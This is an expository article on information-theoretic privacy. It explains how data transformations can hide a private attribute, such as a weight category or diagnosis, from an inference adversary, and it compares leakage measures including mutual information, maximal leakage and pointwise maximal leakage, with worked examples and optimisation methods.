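# Learning data transformations that hide a private class from an inference adversary

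## Hiding a class that released data would give away

Privacy against statistical inference is a field that draws on information theory and machine learning. It concerns data that people are willing to share but that can also suggest something they would rather keep private, as a breathing rate can suggest smoking. Researchers look for ways to transform the data before release so that an honest recipient still gets what they need, while anyone trying to guess the private fact does little better than they would without the data.

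In remote health monitoring, a patient at home might send weight readings to a doctor, and an eavesdropper might intercept them to learn the patient's weight category: underweight, healthy, overweight or obese. Aranki and Bajcsy (2015) start from this scenario in *Private Disclosure of Information in Health Tele-monitoring* and observe that the readings need not be secret in themselves. The readings are sensitive only because someone can use them to infer the category, which the patient wants to keep private.

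Some notation helps. The private class, C, is the attribute to hide, here the weight category. The original data, X, are the readings. A release map turns X into the released data, Z, which is what everyone else sees. The map can be a fixed rule, such as rounding to the nearest ten kilograms, or a random one, such as adding noise. Some problems also have a useful label, Y, which an honest recipient should be able to learn from Z. The inference adversary is anyone who sees Z and tries to guess C. When the release map works on X alone, the variables form a chain:

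C → X → Z

The arrows denote a Markov chain, which means that Z depends on C only through X. If you already know X, learning C doesn't change the probabilities of Z.

### What the recipient already knows

Aranki and Bajcsy's scheme relies on the doctor already knowing the patient's weight category. The doctor publishes one reversible encoding rule per category. The patient applies the rule for their own category, and the doctor reverses it to recover the reading exactly. The eavesdropper can look up every rule but does not know which one to reverse. If the rules are well chosen, an intercepted message decodes to a believable reading under every category, so the eavesdropper has little reason to prefer one.

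A release map of this kind is class-dependent, so the chain above no longer describes it: C now affects Z directly as well as through X. This dependence can also make the class easier to infer. For example, a rule that added 500 kg to the readings of obese patients would be perfectly reversible, but it would make their category obvious to everyone.

Most recipients are not in the doctor's position. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (Salamatian, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) considers someone who tells a service which television shows they like in return for recommendations, but wants to hide their political affiliation. Here the service is the adversary. *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012) describes such a recipient as "honest but curious" because it provides the service as agreed but also tries to learn C from whatever it receives.

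A separate code for each class does not help against this recipient, because the service cannot reverse the code without knowing the class, which is what must stay hidden. The service has to use Z as it is, so the map must obscure whatever in X indicates C, and this usually removes some of the information the service wanted. *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases* (Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, 2011) illustrates this loss with a small table in which gender and weight are public and cancer status is private. Changing the gender in one entry makes cancer status harder to predict. Recording nearly everyone as male would hide more, but the published table would be much less useful.

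Some cases fall in between. In *Variable-Length Coding with Zero and Non-Zero Privacy Leakage*, the sender and the recipient share a secret key that the adversary lacks. The key serves the same purpose as the weight category does for the doctor, except that people can replace a key but not a diagnosis. In *Distortion-Constrained Minimax Data Sanitization with Multiple Adversaries*, Moatazedian, Yakimenka and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital that publishes an altered recording of a heart signal, where the signal is the secret. The authorised recipient also holds a protected clinical measurement, and two adversaries each hold some other information about the signal. Which adversary estimates the signal better can change with the amount of distortion the designer allows, so a designer who prepares for only one may choose the wrong one.

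### What the adversary knows

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz assume a strong adversary. It only watches and never tampers, but it has unlimited computing power, and it knows both the joint distribution of C and X in the population and the release map in full. If the map is random, the adversary knows the probability of every output for every input. It does not know which random draw produced a particular release, a point that Moatazedian and colleagues make explicit.

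These assumptions are fairly realistic. Many people need to use the map, so it is hard to keep secret, and Aranki and Bajcsy expect the doctor to be able to publish it. Population statistics are also easy to obtain. Salamatian and colleagues suggest that the designer estimate them from people who have no privacy concerns and publish both their data and their private attribute. An adversary can collect the same labelled examples, pass them through the known map, and train a classifier to predict C from the results.

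Sankar and colleagues note that population statistics alone are not enough to recreate the actual database, but an adversary may also have side knowledge about one individual. In the health example, every message carries the patient's identity, and an eavesdropper who has met the patient starts with a better guess than the population frequencies would give. Aranki and Bajcsy allow for this by measuring how much more an adversary who already knows the sender learns from Z.

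### Measuring the leak in bits

The usual measure of leakage comes from information theory, and it takes three steps to define. The first is entropy, the adversary's uncertainty about C before any release:

H(C) = Σ p(c) log₂ (1/p(c))

The sum runs over the possible classes, and p(c) is the proportion of people in class c. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains log₂ (1/p(c)) as the surprise of finding that someone belongs to class c, so entropy is the average surprise. It is also the smallest average number of bits needed to communicate the class. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If everyone belongs to the same class, the entropy is zero. Uneven classes fall in between. If one of two classes contains 90% of people, H(C) is only 0.47 bits, since the adversary can already guess well.

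Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains after the adversary sees Z. For each possible release z, the adversary revises the probability of each class to p(c|z) = p(c,z)/p(z), and those revised probabilities have an entropy of their own, H(C|Z=z). Averaging over the releases gives

H(C|Z) = Σ p(z) H(C|Z=z)

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z)

Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, describes it as how much we learn about one variable by observing the other. An equivalent formula is

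I(Z;C) = Σ p(c,z) log₂ [p(c,z) / (p(c)p(z))]

This second version compares the actual joint distribution of C and Z with the one they would have if they were independent. Witten uses it to show that mutual information is never negative and equals zero only when C and Z are independent. Independence is the condition for perfect privacy, meaning that the release doesn't change the adversary's beliefs. I(Z;C) also cannot exceed H(C). A reported leak is worth checking against that maximum, because 0.4 bits is a moderate leak for two equally common classes but nearly a total one for the 90% class above.

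Suppose that C is a fair binary class, so that H(C) = 1 bit, and that Z is a single binary value that matches C 90% of the time. Coding theorists call this arrangement a binary symmetric channel, and it appears under that name in *Foundations of information theory for coding theory* (2025). Whichever value the adversary sees, one class now has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is

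h(0.1) = 0.1 log₂ (1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂ (1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

where h(p) is the entropy of a binary variable with probabilities p and 1 − p. The leak is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A release that matched C only 10% of the time would leak exactly as much, because the adversary would simply guess the opposite. To hide a fair binary class completely, a binary release has to match it half the time.

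An adversary will not usually take Z at face value. They may clean it, combine its columns or feed it to a neural network. Call the result W. If the adversary uses nothing else about the person along the way, then C → Z → W is a Markov chain and

I(W;C) ≤ I(Z;C)

This is the data-processing inequality. Bédard's proof is short. It expands the information that Z and W together carry about C in two ways:

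I(C;Z,W) = I(C;W) + I(C;Z|W) = I(C;Z) + I(C;W|Z)

The last term is zero because W depends on C only through Z. Since I(C;Z|W) cannot be negative, I(C;W) is at most I(C;Z). In the binary example, if someone flips a further 10% of the released values at random, the match rate falls to 82% and the leak falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits, and no later step can raise it again.

Mutual information appeals to designers mainly because a proven limit on I(Z;C) also limits how well any classifier, present or future, can infer C from Z. The limit does not cover an adversary with side knowledge, who can combine Z with other information.

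The same inequality applies to the original chain, C → X → Z, and gives I(Z;C) ≤ I(X;C), so a map that uses only X can never leak more about C than the raw data does. Class-dependent maps have no such guarantee, as the 500 kg rule shows.

### Encryption, anonymity and other protections

Encryption protects a message from people who lack the key, but anyone with the key can read all of it, so encryption doesn't help when the recipient is the adversary. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes secrecy, which means hiding information from wiretappers, from privacy, which means hiding the private part from everyone, including the intended receiver.

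Encryption does help in the doctor's case, and Aranki and Bajcsy recommend transforming the data first and then encrypting the result. An attacker who breaks the encryption then finds only the transformed readings. Aranki and Bajcsy also cite earlier work in which researchers drew statistical inferences from encrypted traffic without decrypting it.

Removing names solves a different problem, and the doctor needs the name to know whose reading has arrived. Even where names can be removed, anonymity may not protect the class. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details, such as age and postcode, appears in at least k records, which makes it hard to tell which record belongs to whom. But if all k people in a group have the same diagnosis, an adversary who knows that someone is in the group learns the diagnosis without picking out the record. Sankar and colleagues criticise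 k-anonymity for preventing the disclosure of identities but leaving attributes exposed. They also distinguish their aim from that of differential privacy, which hides whether a person's record is in a dataset, because in many wellness databases everyone knows who the members are and only their disease status is private.

### Where the approach came from

Shannon (1945), a report on secrecy systems, introduced equivocation, which measures secrecy by the uncertainty that remains. In later work on privacy, the word means the conditional entropy of the private data given the release. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed that survey respondents randomise their own answers before handing them over, an early example of a random release map. I. S. Reed's *Information Theory and Privacy in Data Banks* (1973) treated "privacy transformations" for stored data as a problem for information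 theory.

A decade later, *A source coding problem for sources with additional outputs to keep secret* (Yamamoto, 1983) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In this model, a source has two correlated outputs. The sender must convey one to the receiver within a set limit on distortion, the average error in the receiver's reconstruction, while keeping the other as secret as possible "from the receiver or wiretappers". Yamamoto found the largest equivocation that any code can achieve for a given distortion, and the lowest transmission rate that meets both requirements.

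Sankar and colleagues applied this model to databases, first in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Privacy* (2010) and then in the longer 2011 paper. They treated each row as an independent draw from a known distribution, with some columns public and others private, and added side information that the user holds. Their results, like Yamamoto's, describe what is achievable on average over a very large number of rows. Yamamoto had solved the cases in which the encoder sees both outputs or only the public one. Shinohara and Yagi, in *Utility–Privacy Trade-Offs with Limited Leakage for Encoder* (2023), consider an encoder that sees part of the private data, and they include a limit on what the encoder itself may learn.

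du Pin Calmon and Fawaz took a different starting point in 2012. They began with the adversary and asked how much a single release improves its guess. In their framework the adversary states a probability for each class and pays a cost that depends on the true one. If the cost is −log₂ of the probability that the adversary gave to the true class, then before the release its best choice is to state the population frequencies, at an average cost of H(C). After the release its best choice is the revised probabilities p(c|z), at an average cost of H(C|Z). The average saving is H(C) − H(C|Z), which is I(Z;C). Mutual information thus has a direct meaning as the adversary's gain, with no need for a very large database.

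They also showed that when the data take finitely many values, finding the map with the smallest I(Z;C) under a distortion limit is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can find the true minimum. The doctor's version of the problem is harder to optimise because Aranki and Bajcsy's search over reversible class-dependent maps is not convex, and an optimiser can stop at a map that is much worse than the best one.

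## What low mutual information says about an adversary's guess

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz's optimisation minimises a number of bits, but a patient will want to know how often someone who sees the release can guess their diagnosis. Mutual information does limit those guesses. The limit is looser than a small number of bits suggests, and it applies only on average.

### Why the adversary's cost is logarithmic

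The logarithmic cost that du Pin Calmon and Fawaz give their adversary is known as log-loss. The average saving under it equals I(Z;C) because the adversary does best by stating the true probabilities. To see why, suppose that the true probabilities are p(c) and the adversary states q(c). The expected cost is

Σ p(c) log₂ (1/q(c)) = H(C) + D(p‖q)

where D(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log₂ [p(c)/q(c)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p, so any other statement costs more. The divergence also gives another way to write the average saving:

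I(Z;C) = Σ p(z) D(p(c|z) ‖ p(c))

so mutual information is the average distance that a release moves the adversary's beliefs.

Real adversaries' losses are not logarithmic, so the use of log-loss needs justification. du Pin Calmon and Fawaz point out that with three or more classes, log-loss is the only smooth loss that depends only on the probability given to the true class and that an adversary minimises, in expectation, by reporting the probabilities it believes. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, cite a further result that, with two classes, minimising log-loss also minimises an upper bound on any smooth, convex loss that encourages the same truthful reporting. They add that a complete justification for using mutual information as a loss function in learning is still missing.

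For a designer, the most useful defence comes from Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*. Suppose the adversary has some other cost function, unknown to the designer, whose values always lie between −L and L. Then

average gain from seeing Z ≤ 2√2 · L · √I(Z;C)

with I in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A designer who limits I(Z;C) thus limits every adversary of this kind without knowing what it wants.

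The proof fixes one release z and compares the adversary's old statement with its new one. The old statement was already the best under the population probabilities p(c), so any gain from switching must come from the differences between p(c|z) and p(c). The losses of the two statements differ by at most 2L for any class, so the gain is at most 2L Σ |p(c|z) − p(c)|. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most √(2D), where D is the divergence in nats between the new beliefs and the old. Averaging over z then gives the theorem, because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average.

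### From bits to percentage points

When the adversary names a class and is either right or wrong, the general theorem applies with L = 1, but a direct argument gives a limit four times tighter.

Without the release, the baseline guess is right with probability max p(c). After seeing z, the adversary switches to the class c* that is now most likely. The improvement is at most p(c*|z) − p(c*), since the baseline class was at least as common as c* to begin with. Two distributions can differ on a single class by at most half of Σ |p(c|z) − p(c)|, so Pinsker's inequality limits the improvement to √(D/2). Averaging over releases and converting to bits gives

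gain in accuracy ≤ √((ln 2 / 2) · I(Z;C))

| Leak in bits | Limit on the gain, in percentage points | Largest gain possible for a fair binary class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| 0.1 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.001 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.0003 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The limit on the adversary's gain in accuracy grows with the square root of the leak, so cutting the leak a hundredfold cuts the limit only tenfold. Keeping the limit below one percentage point requires a leak below about 0.0003 bits. The last column shows the gain for the binary symmetric channel, which gives an adversary the most accuracy per bit when the two classes are equally common. At small leaks this gain almost reaches the limit, so no proof could lower the limit at 0.01 bits much below 5.9 points.

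A small gain in accuracy, however, does not imply a small leak. Suppose that 10% of people have a diagnosis, and that a release flags 10% of the population, 45% of whom have it. The best guess for everyone is still "no diagnosis", and it is still right 90% of the time. But the probability that a flagged person has the diagnosis has risen from 10% to 45%. The mutual information is 0.07 bits, even though accuracy has not changed.

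### Two releases that leak the same amount

The limits in the table apply to the average over everyone and don't show how the leak is spread across individuals. Two releases about a fair binary class show how much the spread can matter.

The first release prints the class for a random 1% of people and a blank for the rest. Coding theorists call this an erasure channel. Seeing the class removes one bit of uncertainty and seeing a blank removes none, so the average leak is 0.01 bits. The second release prints a class for everyone, but it is correct only 55.9% of the time, which also leaks 0.01 bits.

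Among 100,000 people, the erasure release reveals the private class of 1,000 with certainty. The adversary would have guessed half of those correctly anyway, so it gains only 500 correct guesses. The noisy release adds about 5,900 correct guesses, but the adversary is never more than 55.9% sure of anyone's class.

| Measure | Erasure release | Noisy release |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
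| Accuracy of the best guess | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sibson information of order 2 | 0.012 bits | 0.020 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 0.014 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Maximum information leakage | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |
| Pointwise maximal leakage, worst outcome | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| Worst-case likelihood ratio | infinite | 1.27 |

The two releases have equal mutual information, but the noisy release is worse on the next three rows and the erasure release is worse on the last three. Choosing a measure therefore also means choosing which of these harms to prevent.

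### Limiting the most informative outcome

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz proposed maximum information leakage alongside the average. It replaces the average over releases with the largest value:

max over z of [H(C) − H(C|Z=z)]

A limit on this quantity means that no single release removes more than that much uncertainty. It also limits mutual information, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. The extra computation is modest. For a fixed limit, finding the least distorting map that meets it is a convex problem, so a designer can search over limits and solve one such problem at each step. Salamatian and colleagues note that the average and the maximum are both zero at perfect privacy, so the choice between them matters only when some leak remains.

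This measure has a weakness when the classes are uneven, because it compares amounts of uncertainty and does not account for which class the adversary thinks is more likely. If one release in a hundred raises the probability of the diagnosis from 10% to 90%, the adversary goes from being 90% sure of one class to being 90% sure of the other. Its uncertainty has not changed, so that outcome counts as zero, and the maximum over all outcomes is only 0.026 bits.

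The divergence D(p(c|z)‖p(c)) avoids this problem and is 2.5 bits for the same outcome. *An Algorithm for Enhancing Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in the Privacy Funnel* (Zarrabian and Sadeghi, 2024) limits this divergence for every release and calls it a semi-pointwise measure, because it averages over classes but not over releases. With two equally likely classes, the divergence gives the same values as maximum information leakage.

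### Limiting every possible guess

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, measure leakage by how much seeing Z helps an adversary guess some U. U might be C or something that depends on C, such as which drug a patient takes, and the designer does not know which U the adversary wants to guess. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor, over every possible U, by which seeing Z can raise the chance of guessing U correctly.

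There are infinitely many candidates for U, but the answer has a simple formula:

L(C→Z) = log₂ Σ max_c p(z|c)

The sum adds up, over all releases z, the largest value of p(z|c) for any class c. The first half of the proof replaces every p(z|c) with that largest value, which can only help the adversary. Its probability of success is then the probability that a blind guess is right multiplied by the sum, so this product is an upper limit. The second half shows that one particular U reaches the limit. Issa and colleagues build it by splitting each class into pieces about as probable as the rarest class. A blind guess at the piece is then very unlikely to be right, while an adversary who sees z can pick a piece of the class that makes z most likely.

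A maximal leakage of ℓ bits therefore guarantees that no guess becomes more than 2^ℓ times as likely to succeed. The noisy release has a maximal leakage of 0.16 bits, which gives a factor of 2^0.16 ≈ 1.12 and matches the rise in the success rate from 50% to 55.9%. The guarantee still holds if the adversary has several tries, counts a near miss as a success or chooses its target after seeing the release. It depends only on which classes occur, not on how common each one is, which is an advantage for a designer with poor population statistics.

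The measures differ more when the private class has many possible values. *Maximal Information Leakage based Privacy Preserving Data Disclosure Mechanisms* (Xiao and Khisti, 2019) gives an example in which the private value is a binary number with any even number of digits. With 20 digits, the number has about a million equally likely values. One release prints the number if it is even and prints 1 otherwise. Another always prints the last 11 digits. The first has lower mutual information, 10.5 bits against 11, but the adversary can recover the number half the time from the first release and only once in 512 times from the second. Maximal leakage ranks the two correctly, at about 19 bits for the first and 11 for the second.

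A limit on maximal leakage is stricter than the same limit on mutual information, because maximal leakage is never below mutual information. Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on maximal leakage. For the noisy release, maximal leakage is 16 times the mutual information. If the designer adds noise until the mutual information is 0.0001 bits, the ratio rises to about 170, because near independence mutual information shrinks with the square of the gain in accuracy, while maximal leakage shrinks only in proportion to it. Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate from data when some classes are rare. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the number of possible releases divided by the probability of the rarest class, and the designer must know a lower limit on that probability. Mutual information is also difficult to estimate from samples,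 for different reasons.

Sibson information covers the ground between the two measures. For an order α above 1 it is

I_α(C;Z) = [α/(α−1)] log₂ Σ (Σ p(c) p(z|c)^α)^(1/α)

where the inner sum runs over classes and the outer one over releases. As α approaches 1 it becomes mutual information, and as α grows without limit it becomes maximal leakage. Since it never falls as the order rises, a limit at any of these orders also limits mutual information. Xiao and Khisti use a finite order as an approximation to maximal leakage when they fit release maps. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a related family, maximal α-leakage, with the same two endpoints. An intermediate order is a reasonable compromise, although a limit on it is harder to explain to a patient than a limit on correct guesses.

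### Limiting each outcome separately

Maximal leakage is still an average over releases, which is why the erasure release scores so well on it. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, make the point with three equally likely secrets and two maps, each with a maximal leakage of exactly 1 bit. One map reveals the secret with certainty in a sixth of all releases. Under the other, the adversary is never more than two-thirds sure. They suggest that an average may not be enough in strict settings such as healthcare, and propose a measure for each outcome:

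ℓ(C→z) = log₂ max_c [p(c|z)/p(c)]

This is pointwise maximal leakage. It measures the largest factor by which seeing z increases the adversary's probability for any class. If ℓ is at most 1 bit for every z, no release can more than double the probability of any class. As with maximal leakage, the guarantee covers any guess that depends on C, and later processing of the release cannot increase the largest value of ℓ. Averaging 2^ℓ over releases gives 2 to the power of the maximal leakage.

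Unlike maximal leakage, the pointwise measure depends on how common each class is, so the designer has to know or estimate the population frequencies. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) addresses the case where only a sample is available. This dependence also means that a single limit affects classes differently. A class containing 1% of people can have a pointwise leakage of up to 6.6 bits, while a class containing 90% can't exceed about 0.15 bits, because its probability can only rise from 90% to 100%. A limit of 0.16 bits would therefore let a release confirm that someone belongs to the 90% class, which also rules out every other class.

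Bounding the worst-case likelihood ratio does rule this out. This ratio is the largest value of p(z|c)/p(z|c′) over all releases and all pairs of classes. A bound on it limits how far a release can shift the odds between any two classes, whatever the adversary believed beforehand. Local differential privacy sets such a bound. The ratio is infinite if any release is possible under one class and impossible under another, even if that release almost never occurs. A designer who bounds the ratio must therefore eliminate every such release, which can make the released data much less useful.

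Ordinary differential privacy limits the ratio only between databases that differ in one record, and du Pin Calmon and Fawaz show that this may leave mutual information arbitrarily large. Their example adds noise to a count whose possible values lie far apart. The noise satisfies differential privacy, but anyone can remove it by rounding to the nearest possible value.

Zarrabian and Sadeghi show that if no class's probability can grow by more than a factor of 2^ε, then the divergence at every release is at most ε bits, and so is the mutual information. The reverse does not hold. They warn that a designer who enforces a mutual information budget of ε by limiting the growth factor may leak far less than the budget allows and make the data much less useful. In tests on 100 randomly generated distributions, limiting the divergence instead kept more of the useful information for the same budget.

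### Rare failures and worst cases

A privacy guarantee can limit the pointwise leakage of most releases while allowing a small probability of failure. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) shows that such a guarantee can stop holding when someone processes the released data. In its example, there are four equally likely secrets and four outputs. Two of the outputs reveal the secret completely and together occur 10% of the time. The other two raise the probability of any secret by a factor of at most 10/9, so the 10/9 limit holds in 90% of cases. But if the recipient merges each revealing output with one of the others, both merged outputs raise some secret's probability by a factor of 6/5, so every release exceeds the limit.

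The merged data contain no more information than before, as the data-processing inequality requires. The guarantee fails because its form did not account for how bad the rare cases were. The leakage envelope fixes this. It is the smallest limit on leakage that holds with the stated failure probability after any processing of the release. Computing it exactly can be hard, but maximal leakage gives an upper limit. Considering only processing that reduces the release to two values gives a lower limit that is quick to compute.

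Finding good maps is easier under a strict pointwise limit, because the limit is a set of linear constraints on the map. *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Song and Oechtering, 2026) uses this to design maps that never produce the most harmful errors. Song and Oechtering forbid the worst outputs for each input, use a linear solver to check whether any map meets a given leakage limit, and narrow the limit by bisection. The problem grows with the number of inputs times the number of outputs and soon becomes too large to solve, so they also offer a shortcut that spreads the probability equally over the permitted outputs. The shortcut is usually but not always optimal.

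Their test shows how much accuracy can be lost under such a guarantee. The data are a count from 0 to 6, with every value equally likely, and the penalty for an error is its square, plus 1 if the released count is too low. The worst possible penalty is 37. The shortcut could not lower it until the leakage limit allowed the probability of some count to grow by a factor of 7/3, when it fell to 17. A likelihood-ratio limit could never have lowered it, because such a limit does not let a designer forbid an output for some inputs and allow it for others.

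A worst-case analysis can also consider different prior beliefs the adversary might hold. In *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the prior beliefs that maximise the mutual information about one record, among all beliefs with at least a set amount of uncertainty about the whole database. Their algorithm alternates between optimising some of the unknowns and optimising the rest, holding the others fixed each time. They prove only local convergence, so the algorithm may stop at a prior that isn't the worst and underestimate the leak. The result is therefore more useful for finding problems in a map than as evidence that a map is safe.

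### When an average is acceptable

Issa and colleagues think averaging is reasonable if the designer can tolerate a release that gives the secret away, provided it is rare enough, or if the leakage is much the same for every release. The noisy release meets the second condition because both of its outcomes are equally informative. The erasure release could meet only the first, and whether 1% is rare enough depends on what happens to the people it exposes.

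Mutual information limits how many people can have their class revealed with certainty. It is the average of the divergences D(p(c|z)‖p(c)), none of which is negative, and revealing a class of probability p(c) with certainty gives a divergence of log₂ (1/p(c)) bits. For a fair binary class that is 1 bit, so a leak of 0.01 bits can expose at most 1% of people, or 10,000 in a database of a million. The erasure release exposes exactly that many. For a diagnosis that 10% of people have, each certain disclosure takes 3.3 bits, so the same leak could reveal the diagnosis of at most 0.3% of the population, which is 3% of the people who have it.

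## How much can be hidden while the data stay useful

A transformation that outputs the same word for everyone leaks nothing, but its output is useless. A limit on leakage must therefore be paired with a requirement that the data stay useful. Designers state this requirement in two main ways, and their choice affects how hard it is to find the best transformation.

### Distortion and the privacy funnel

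The distortion problem, which du Pin Calmon and Fawaz studied, limits the average error in the released data:

minimise I(Z;C) subject to Σ p(x) p(z|x) d(x,z) ≤ D

Here d(x,z) is the penalty for releasing z when the true value is x, such as the squared difference in kilograms, and D is the largest average penalty the designer will accept. The unknowns are the release probabilities p(z|x).

This problem is convex, as mixing two maps shows. Suppose both maps meet the limit, and the data holder secretly tosses a coin for each record to decide which one to use. The mixture's average penalty is the average of the two maps' penalties, so the mixture also meets the limit, and its leakage is at most the average of their leakages. So if no small change improves a map, no large change will either, and an optimiser that keeps making small improvements will reach the true minimum.

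Some data have no natural penalty, however. It is hard to say how bad it is to swap one television show for another. Makhdoumi and colleagues therefore use log-loss for usefulness as well as for privacy. A recipient who states probabilities for X after seeing Z pays H(X|Z) on average, and limiting that cost is the same as requiring Z to carry a minimum amount of information about X. They call the resulting problem the privacy funnel:

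minimise I(Z;C) subject to I(Z;X) ≥ R

Mixing two maps that meet this requirement can produce one that does not. Suppose X is a fair binary value, and one map releases X while another releases its opposite. Each map conveys 1 bit, because a recipient who knows which map was used can recover X. But if a secret coin toss picks the map, the released value conveys nothing about X. The privacy funnel is therefore not convex, and an optimiser can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, as in Aranki and Bajcsy's search.

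### Searching for a map

An older problem, the information bottleneck, has the opposite aim: it keeps information about C while discarding as much of X as possible. Makhdoumi and colleagues considered reusing its standard algorithm, but nothing guarantees that the algorithm will settle on a solution to either problem. They wrote a greedy one instead:

1. Start by releasing X unchanged, so that every value has its own output.
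2. Consider every pair of outputs that could become a single output without taking I(Z;X) below R.
3. Merge the pair that reduces I(Z;C) the most.
4. Repeat until no permitted merge remains.

Each step is cheap, because merging outputs z₁ and z₂ into z₁₂ affects only their own terms. The leakage falls by

p(z₁₂) H(C|z₁₂) − p(z₁) H(C|z₁) − p(z₂) H(C|z₂)

which is large when both outputs are common and they suggest different classes. The finished map is a lookup table with no randomness.

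Makhdoumi and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on 1994 US census data. They released age group, gender and education level, which have 56 possible combinations, and tried to hide age group and income level. They also ran a version that seeks the largest leak at each level of usefulness, to show how much a careless design might reveal. The greedy algorithm makes the best available choice at each step, but it may still miss the best overall map.

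Upper and lower limits on the best possible leak help in judging a result. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, derived limits for any map that conveys at least u bits about X:

max(0, u − H(X|C)) ≤ smallest possible leak ≤ u · I(X;C) / H(X)

The upper limit comes from a very crude map that releases X for a random fraction u/H(X) of people and erases it for the rest. If an optimised map leaks more than this, its designer should discard it. The lower limit holds because Z can carry at most H(X|C) bits about X beyond what it reveals about C.

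Some later solvers instead replace the mutual informations with approximations that a neural network can optimise. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) tested one of these, DCA, on artificial data and found that it left about as much leakage as methods that protect only against linear predictors. Other solvers split the problem into simpler parts and alternate between them. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar use such a method in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) for the case where no leakage is allowed.

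### Hiding the class completely

A release that leaks nothing about the private class can often still be useful. Suppose a reading X is equally likely to be low, middle or high, and the private condition C affects 20%, 50% and 80% of people in those groups. Publishing X leaks 0.19 bits about C. Suppose the map instead releases only whether the reading is "middle" or "extreme". Half of the people in the middle group have the condition, and so do half of those in the extreme group, which is an equal mixture of low and high readings. The release therefore leaks nothing about C but keeps 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in X. With R set at 0.9 bits, the greedy algorithm finds this map in one merge.

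The example works because of a relationship between the class probabilities. Write p(c|x) as a vector for each value of X, which here gives (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). The middle vector is the average of the other two, so the three are linearly dependent. In general, dependence means that there are weights v(x), not all zero, for which

Σ v(x) p(c|x) = 0 for every class c

Information theorists call this condition weak independence. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) builds on an earlier theorem that a map using only X can be both perfectly private and informative exactly when the condition holds.

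This is because perfect privacy requires the adversary's probability for each class c to be the same before and after it sees z. These probabilities are Σ p(c|x)p(x) and Σ p(c|x)p(x|z), so the differences p(x|z) − p(x) must be weights of this kind. If z contains any information about X, some of the differences are not zero. Conversely, a designer who has such weights can build a release from them. The weights always sum to zero, so adding a small multiple of them to p(x) gives one valid distribution over X, and subtracting the same multiple gives another. A map with two equally common outputs, one for each distribution, reveals some information about X but none about C.

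The vectors are always dependent when X has more possible values than there are classes. So if the diagnosis is yes-or-no and the reading has three or more values, some perfectly private release always exists. If the reading has only two values, the vectors are dependent only when they are equal, in which case the reading gives no information about the diagnosis.

When the vectors are linearly independent but close to being dependent, a release can give a lot of useful information while leaking only a little about C. Calmon and colleagues measure this with principal inertia components, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure separate parts of the dependence between C and X. When X has no more values than C, the smallest component is zero exactly when a useful release can reveal nothing about C. If it is above zero, it is an upper limit on the lowest achievable ratio of private bits leaked to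 useful bits released.

They also show that this component shrinks exponentially with the number of independent pairs of C and X in the data. Suppose a person has an independent private yes-or-no state on each of ten days, and each day's binary reading matches that day's state 90% of the time. The smallest component is 0.64 for one day but 0.012 for all ten. Releasing whether the number of positive readings is odd or even conveys 1 bit about the readings and leaks only 0.008 bits about the states. Few recipients would want that bit, though, and the result does not apply when all ten readings reflect one unchanging diagnosis.

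### The best release with no leak

The privacy funnel is hard to solve in general but much easier when the leak must be exactly zero. Rassouli and Gündüz reduce this case to a linear programme, which standard software can solve to a true optimum. They start with all the distributions over X that would leave the adversary's beliefs about C unchanged. These distributions form a shape with flat sides, and the best release uses only its corners. The linear programme chooses how often to use each corner so that together they reproduce the population distribution of X and leave the recipient as little uncertainty as possible.

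The three-value example has only two corners, "certainly middle" and "low or high with equal probability", so a perfectly private release based on X alone can convey at most 0.92 bits.

Rassouli and Gündüz work through a larger case in which X has four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Given each of these values in turn, the probability of one of the two private classes is 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The best release has three outputs and conveys 0.91 of the 1.75 bits in X. A recipient who uses it to guess X is right 72% of the time, compared with 50% without it. The same approach also works for minimising mean squared error, which it reduces from 1.11 to 0.24 in this case.

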